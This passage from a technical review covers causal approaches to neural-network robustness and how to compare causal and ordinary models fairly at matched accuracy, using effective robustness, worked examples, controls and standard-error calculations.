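2. Run the network on one input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the activity of those neurons.
3. Run it on a second input, such as (1, 2, 3), but replace their activity with the recorded values.
4. Calculate what the causal diagram would output after the same swap. Here $S = 9$ comes from the first input and $c = 3$ from the second, so the answer is 12.
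5. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to 12.

If the loss on these swaps reaches zero, the diagram is guaranteed to be a faithful abstraction of the network. In the 2021 experiments, the method also improved systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. It did better than two alternatives that used the same causal diagrams, one to train the network on additional tasks and the other to generate extra training examples, so the gain can't come only from giving the network the diagram's information.

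This is some of the most direct evidence that imposing causal structure on a network's internal computation can help under distribution shift. It applies to new combinations in tasks where the designers already know a correct diagram. It doesn't show whether the same training would protect a network from small adversarial changes.

A simpler method is to remove spurious inputs, if designers know which ones they are. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an agent built this way for CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent closed 99.8–100% of the performance gap that spurious features caused in the paper's own version of the task. Because the agent was built to ignore those features, the result confirms that the method works when someone has already identified them, but it doesn't show that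 an agent can identify them itself.

### Networks with the same output

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks that produce the same image but are organised very differently inside. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations, which split information that belongs together into disconnected pieces (fractured) and let functions that should be independent influence each other (entangled). For example, a network that draws a face might have no single part that controls the size of both eyes, and a change meant for one eye might also distort the mouth.

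The comparison shows that a correct output is weak evidence of orderly internal structure. It is still a conjecture that disorder makes a network less robust to distribution shift or adversarial attack. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues, without an experiment, that two internal representations, like two causal models, can agree on observed data but disagree under interventions.

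Whether such a disagreement affects robustness depends on where it appears. If two classifiers give the same answer to every possible input, including every attacked one, they are equally robust, whatever their internal organisation. Their internal differences could then matter only if someone changes the networks, for instance by retraining them on new data. If the classifiers agree only on the inputs researchers have tried, one may still be much easier to fool.

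## How to compare models at matched accuracy

Few of the experiments described so far compared a causal model with an ordinary one of the same accuracy. Their results are hard to interpret because a model that is more accurate on familiar data is usually more accurate after a shift too, whatever its internal structure. Researchers can correct for this by comparing a causal model's accuracy after a shift with that of ordinary models that were equally accurate before it. They also need to hold other factors equal, such as model size and training data.

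### Why raw comparisons mislead

Ranking models by out-of-distribution accuracy favours models that are better overall. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate after the shift, but they would call the first more robust because it lost only 5 points, compared with 14 for the second.

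Accuracy can also create misleading correlations. An earlier study found that accuracy on colour-distorted images correlated with robustness on video at r near 0.95. When Taori and colleagues corrected for accuracy on ordinary images, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.5. More accurate models do well on both tests, which could explain much of the original correlation. However, the two studies also prepared their video data differently.

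Ranking models by how much accuracy they lose favors weak models, because they have less accuracy to lose. Dividing the loss by the starting accuracy doesn't fix this. In the comparison by Ness and colleagues on CIFAR-10, CAMA lost a smaller share of its accuracy than CausalAdv, although it classified only about half as many attacked images correctly.

Generative models can have the same problem. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* found that variational autoencoders with disentangled codes were harder to attack but reconstructed images less accurately. A model that reproduces little detail may leave an attacker with little to change. The paper also applied the same methods to autoencoders with several layers of internal variables, which were robust and reconstructed images accurately. This is better evidence that disentanglement improves robustness, because poor reconstructions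 can't explain the result.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They used the 78 classifiers with ordinary training to estimate a baseline $\beta(x)$, the out-of-distribution accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with in-distribution accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above this baseline:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

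An ordinary model should have an effective robustness of about zero.

To estimate the baseline, they convert both accuracies to the logit scale, fit a straight line, and convert the prediction back to an accuracy:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{logit}\,\beta(x) = a\,\text{logit}(x) + b$$

The logit scale, like the probit scale that Miller and colleagues use, gives more weight to improvements near 100%, so an increase from 90% to 93% counts about as much as one from 50% to 60%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fitted such a line to average accuracy across several shifted versions of ImageNet and got $a = 0.76$ and $b = -1.49$, with a correlation of 0.99. The line predicts that an ordinary model will average about 35% on the shifted versions if its ImageNet accuracy is 76%, and about 46% if it is 85%.

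Most methods designed to improve robustness gave models little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the largest effective robustness Taori and colleagues highlight among the more accurate models is 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 image classes instead of the usual 1,000.

### A worked example

Suppose we have two ordinary models and a causal one, with these accuracies in per cent:

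| Model | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ordinary model | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| Larger ordinary model | 90 | 74 | −16 |
| Causal model | 84 | 67 | −17 |

The causal model does better than the smaller ordinary model on every measure and worse than the larger one on every measure. To find out whether it is more robust than its accuracy would suggest, we draw a straight line between the two ordinary models. The line rises by 14 points out-of-distribution for every 10 points in-distribution, so at 84% it predicts

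$$60 + \frac{84-80}{90-80}\times(74-60) = 65.6$$

The causal model's effective robustness is therefore $67 - 65.6 = 1.4$ points. Someone who wants the most accurate model after this shift should still choose the larger ordinary model, which is 7 points better.

On the logit scale, the baseline at 84% accuracy is 65.0% and the effective robustness is 2.0 points. The choice of scale matters because two models aren't enough to determine the baseline's shape. Testing additional ordinary models with accuracies near 84% would make the result depend less on the scale.

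An effect of 1.4 points is also not much larger than the differences between ordinary models. Taori and colleagues' collection includes two ordinary ResNet-50 networks from different sources. On ImageNetV2, one is 0.3 points above the baseline and the other 0.6 points below.

### When the baseline is wrong

Some shifts don't produce a straight line on any of these scales. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 do little better on it than guessing. Above that level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy adds at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on either side of this bend, since a single line would make some ordinary models look robust and others fragile.

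The baseline also depends on the training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the in-distribution test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was YFCC. A model scores lower on a test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its baseline and raises its apparent effective robustness. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) found no clear line among models trained on a wide range of data sets.

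The ordinary models in the baseline can have smaller training sets than the causal model, but their data should come from the same source, because the source matters more than the amount. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), changing only the size of the training set doesn't affect effective robustness on the natural shifts studied. Taori and colleagues found the same on ImageNetV2, even when they cut the ImageNet training set to a thirty-second of its size.

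There is no equivalent baseline for adversarial attacks, because networks without adversarial training usually have almost no robust accuracy, whatever their clean accuracy. A fair baseline would be a set of adversarially trained networks with different trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. For example, Kim and colleagues improved the robust accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 by adding CAFE to TRADES, but HELP without CAFE was slightly more accurate than TRADES with CAFE, both under attack (42.9% against 42.7%) and without an attack (77.4% against 77.0%).

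Robustness to attacks is also a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Among models that were not trained in the standard way, Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = −0.05) between performance under attack and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A causal model therefore needs separate comparisons for attacks and natural shifts.

### What else has to be equal

Two models with the same accuracy may still differ in other ways that affect robustness. A fair comparison should keep the following equal:

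- the number of parameters and, where possible, the architecture
- the pretraining data, including any labels
- information about the factors behind each example or the environment it came from
- adversarial training, including the attack it uses
- the number of settings tried and the data used to choose among them
- the strength of the attack in the final test

Pretraining can have a large effect. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* compared two ways of adapting a ResNet-50 to OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles. One retrained the whole network on three of the styles, and the other retrained only the last layer. Retraining the whole network should have worked better if the network had learned to handle the fourth style mainly from the other three.

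| Pretraining | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images with labels | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| Images without labels (MoCo-v2) | 43.4 | 57.3 |

The figures are average percentage accuracy on the held-out style. With labelled pretraining, changing only the last layer was enough to do better, so much of the accuracy probably came from pretraining on similar labelled photographs. The paper recommends pretraining without labels or, if the data set is large enough, not pretraining at all.

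The same paper measured how much accuracy researchers can gain by choosing settings on the test data. In four groups of domains, the average gain ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points. A gain of 1.26 points is larger than the average advantage of any specialised method over ERM in DomainBed. When one choice of settings had to work for three test domains, the gain fell by 35% to 79%.

Information about factors or environments can be harder to equalise, because some causal methods can't run without it. The ordinary model should then receive the same information in another form, for instance by learning to predict the labelled factors as an extra task.

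Using the same attack on both models isn't always enough, because one model's gradients may be masked. Each model should be tested with an adaptive attack designed for it, under the same limit on how much the input can change.

### Four ways to make the comparison

#### Matched checkpoints

Researchers can save copies of both models throughout training and compare copies with the same in-distribution accuracy. If the ordinary model is too accurate to match, they can also train it on less data. This method needs only one model of each kind, although more would be better.

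But if the causal model reaches 84% at the end of training and the ordinary one passes 84% early on, the two copies also differ in how long they have trained. Training time could affect robustness by itself, as it did for the network that Nakkiran trained on partly mislabelled images. Researchers can check whether the result depends on how they matched the models by comparing them at several levels of accuracy, and by using both early stopping and smaller training sets to match them.

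#### A fitted baseline

Effective robustness compares the causal model with a range of ordinary models and doesn't require an exact match in accuracy. The scatter around the baseline shows how much ordinary models vary. The main difficulties are training many ordinary models on the same data and checking that they follow a simple curve. The baseline should also extend as far as the causal model's accuracy, since the curve might bend outside the range of the ordinary models.

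#### Same behaviour, different internals

Two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. To match them more closely, researchers could train an ordinary network to copy the causal model's answers on data from the training distribution. If the two give the same answer to 98% of new inputs from that distribution, their accuracies differ by at most 2 percentage points, and most of their mistakes are the same.

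If the causal model then did better after a shift, the difference would have to come from how the two models handle unfamiliar inputs. If the copy did equally well, a network would not need the causal structure inside it to handle that shift, although the structure might have been needed to produce the answers the copy learned from. Researchers would also need to run the swap test on the copy, in case it had developed the same causal structure.

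#### A wrong causal graph

A causal model usually differs from an ordinary one in several ways, which may include separate modules, fewer connections and a different training objective. To isolate the effect of the causal graph, researchers can keep these features but connect the modules according to a wrong graph. If the model is just as robust with the wrong graph, the benefit didn't come from matching the true causes.

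The model that Scherrer and colleagues restricted to direct effects is such a control, because it reverses every arrow in the true graph but keeps the same number of links. In every setting, it did worse than the model restricted to direct causes.

A reversed graph isn't a neutral control, because effects may contain more or less information than causes. A random graph with the same number of links avoids favouring effects, but many of its inputs will be irrelevant, so a model that uses it will probably be less accurate even before the shift. Either control works best with a fitted baseline, which shows whether the wrong graph reduced robustness or only accuracy.

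A simpler control removes the causal separation. When Zhang and colleagues tested CausalDiff on 2,000 synthetic examples, they included a version that generates both the image and the label from a single code. Comparing this version with the full model shows the effect of having two codes, but not whether each code has to contain the right information.

Even with matched models, an average can hide an important difference in particular predictions, as it did for predictions of an altered variable's direct causes in Scherrer and colleagues' tests. Researchers should therefore also report results for the predictions or groups that should benefit if the causal argument is correct.

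### The objection to matching

Causal structure might make a model more robust by making it more accurate in general. Suppose that adding it raises in-distribution accuracy from 80% to 90% and out-of-distribution accuracy from 60% to 74%, and that 74% is what the baseline predicts for a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy. The model's effective robustness is then zero, even though its out-of-distribution accuracy rose by 14 points. Comparing models at matched in-distribution accuracy removes any gain that comes from higher in-distribution accuracy, which in this case is all 14 points.

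Matching accuracy can also prevent researchers from holding other factors constant. If a causal model needs twice as many parameters as an ordinary one to reach 84% accuracy, they can match the two models on accuracy or on size, but not both.

For this reason, studies should report the unmatched result too. Taori and colleagues call it relative robustness, the change in out-of-distribution accuracy when researchers add a method to an existing model $f$ to produce $f'$:

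$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f') - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)$$

In the worked example, the causal model's relative robustness is −7 points if it is a modified version of the larger ordinary model and +7 points if it is a modified version of the smaller one. Its effective robustness is 1.4 points in both cases.

Taori and colleagues argue that a useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness, but not all methods do. On a test of whether classifiers stay correct across neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the average relative robustness for ResNet-50 networks was −8.5 points because adversarial training had made them less accurate overall. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of objects, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7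 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 points.

The unmatched result is more useful for choosing a model, since users care how often it will be right, but the matched result is better evidence of whether causal structure provides any protection beyond higher accuracy.

### How large a difference has to be

Many published gains from causal design are only one or two points. If two models each have an accuracy of about $p$ on separate samples of $n$ images, the standard error of the difference is

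$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 42% robust accuracy and 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference between two models is 0.70 points, so a difference of 2 points is about 2.9 standard errors. CAFE improved robust accuracy by that much on VGG-16 with Mądry's training, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. With 512 images, the number used to test CausalDiff, the standard error would be 3.1 points, and a 2-point difference would be very little evidence that one model is more robust.

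This calculation treats the two networks as fixed, but training either one again with a different random seed would give a slightly different accuracy. The table shows how this variation affects a difference of 2 points on 10,000 images if the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is 0.5 or 1 point.

| Variation between runs | Runs of each model | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
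|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 1 | 0.70 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 points | 1 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 points | 5 | 0.77 | 2.6 |
| 1 point | 1 | 1.58 | 1.3 |
| 1 point | 5 | 0.94 | 2.1 |

Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty from training. To reduce the rest, researchers need more test images or a paired comparison, which counts the images that only one of the two models gets right. If those make up 15% of the images, pairing lowers the sampling standard error from 0.70 to 0.39 points. Effective robustness has further uncertainty because its baseline is also an estimate.

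A consistent pattern across comparisons can be more convincing than any single one. In 17 of Kim and colleagues' 45 comparisons, CAFE changed clean accuracy by no more than half a point. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 17, by an average of 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 points across all 45. So a trade-off with clean accuracy doesn't fully explain CAFE's gains. However, the comparisons aren't independent, since they share data sets and training methods, and Kim and colleagues give no error bars.

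### Which controls the main studies had

None of the studies in the table combined matched accuracy with a wrong-graph control on real images.

| Study | Useful controls | What was missing or unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Scherrer and colleagues, modular networks | Same network size and tuning range; reversed causal graph; ten seeds | Matching on in-distribution accuracy |
| Mittal and colleagues, modular networks | Several model sizes; learned and perfect specialisation | Specialised networks were usually more accurate in-distribution too |
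| Nastl and Hardt, tabular data | Same methods and number of settings for each set of features; random subsets of features | Causal predictors were less accurate in-distribution |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, DomainBed | Same network and number of settings for every method | Pretraining may have included information about the test domains |
| Kim and colleagues, CAFE | Same networks, attacks and adversarial training; similar clean accuracy in 17 of 45 comparisons | Error bars; an attack designed for CAFE |
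| Ness and colleagues, four causal designs | Same attacks; same basic network for three designs | An ordinary network; equal adversarial training; similar clean accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, CausalDiff | Versions with and without separate codes; a non-causal rival with similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | An independent adaptive attack; a large test sample |
| Li and colleagues, generative classifiers | Fitted baseline; no pretraining; equal size on the text data | Equal size on the image data |
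| Benhamza and colleagues, causal autoencoders | Same perturbations for causal and ordinary models | Equal supervision; a wrong causal graph |
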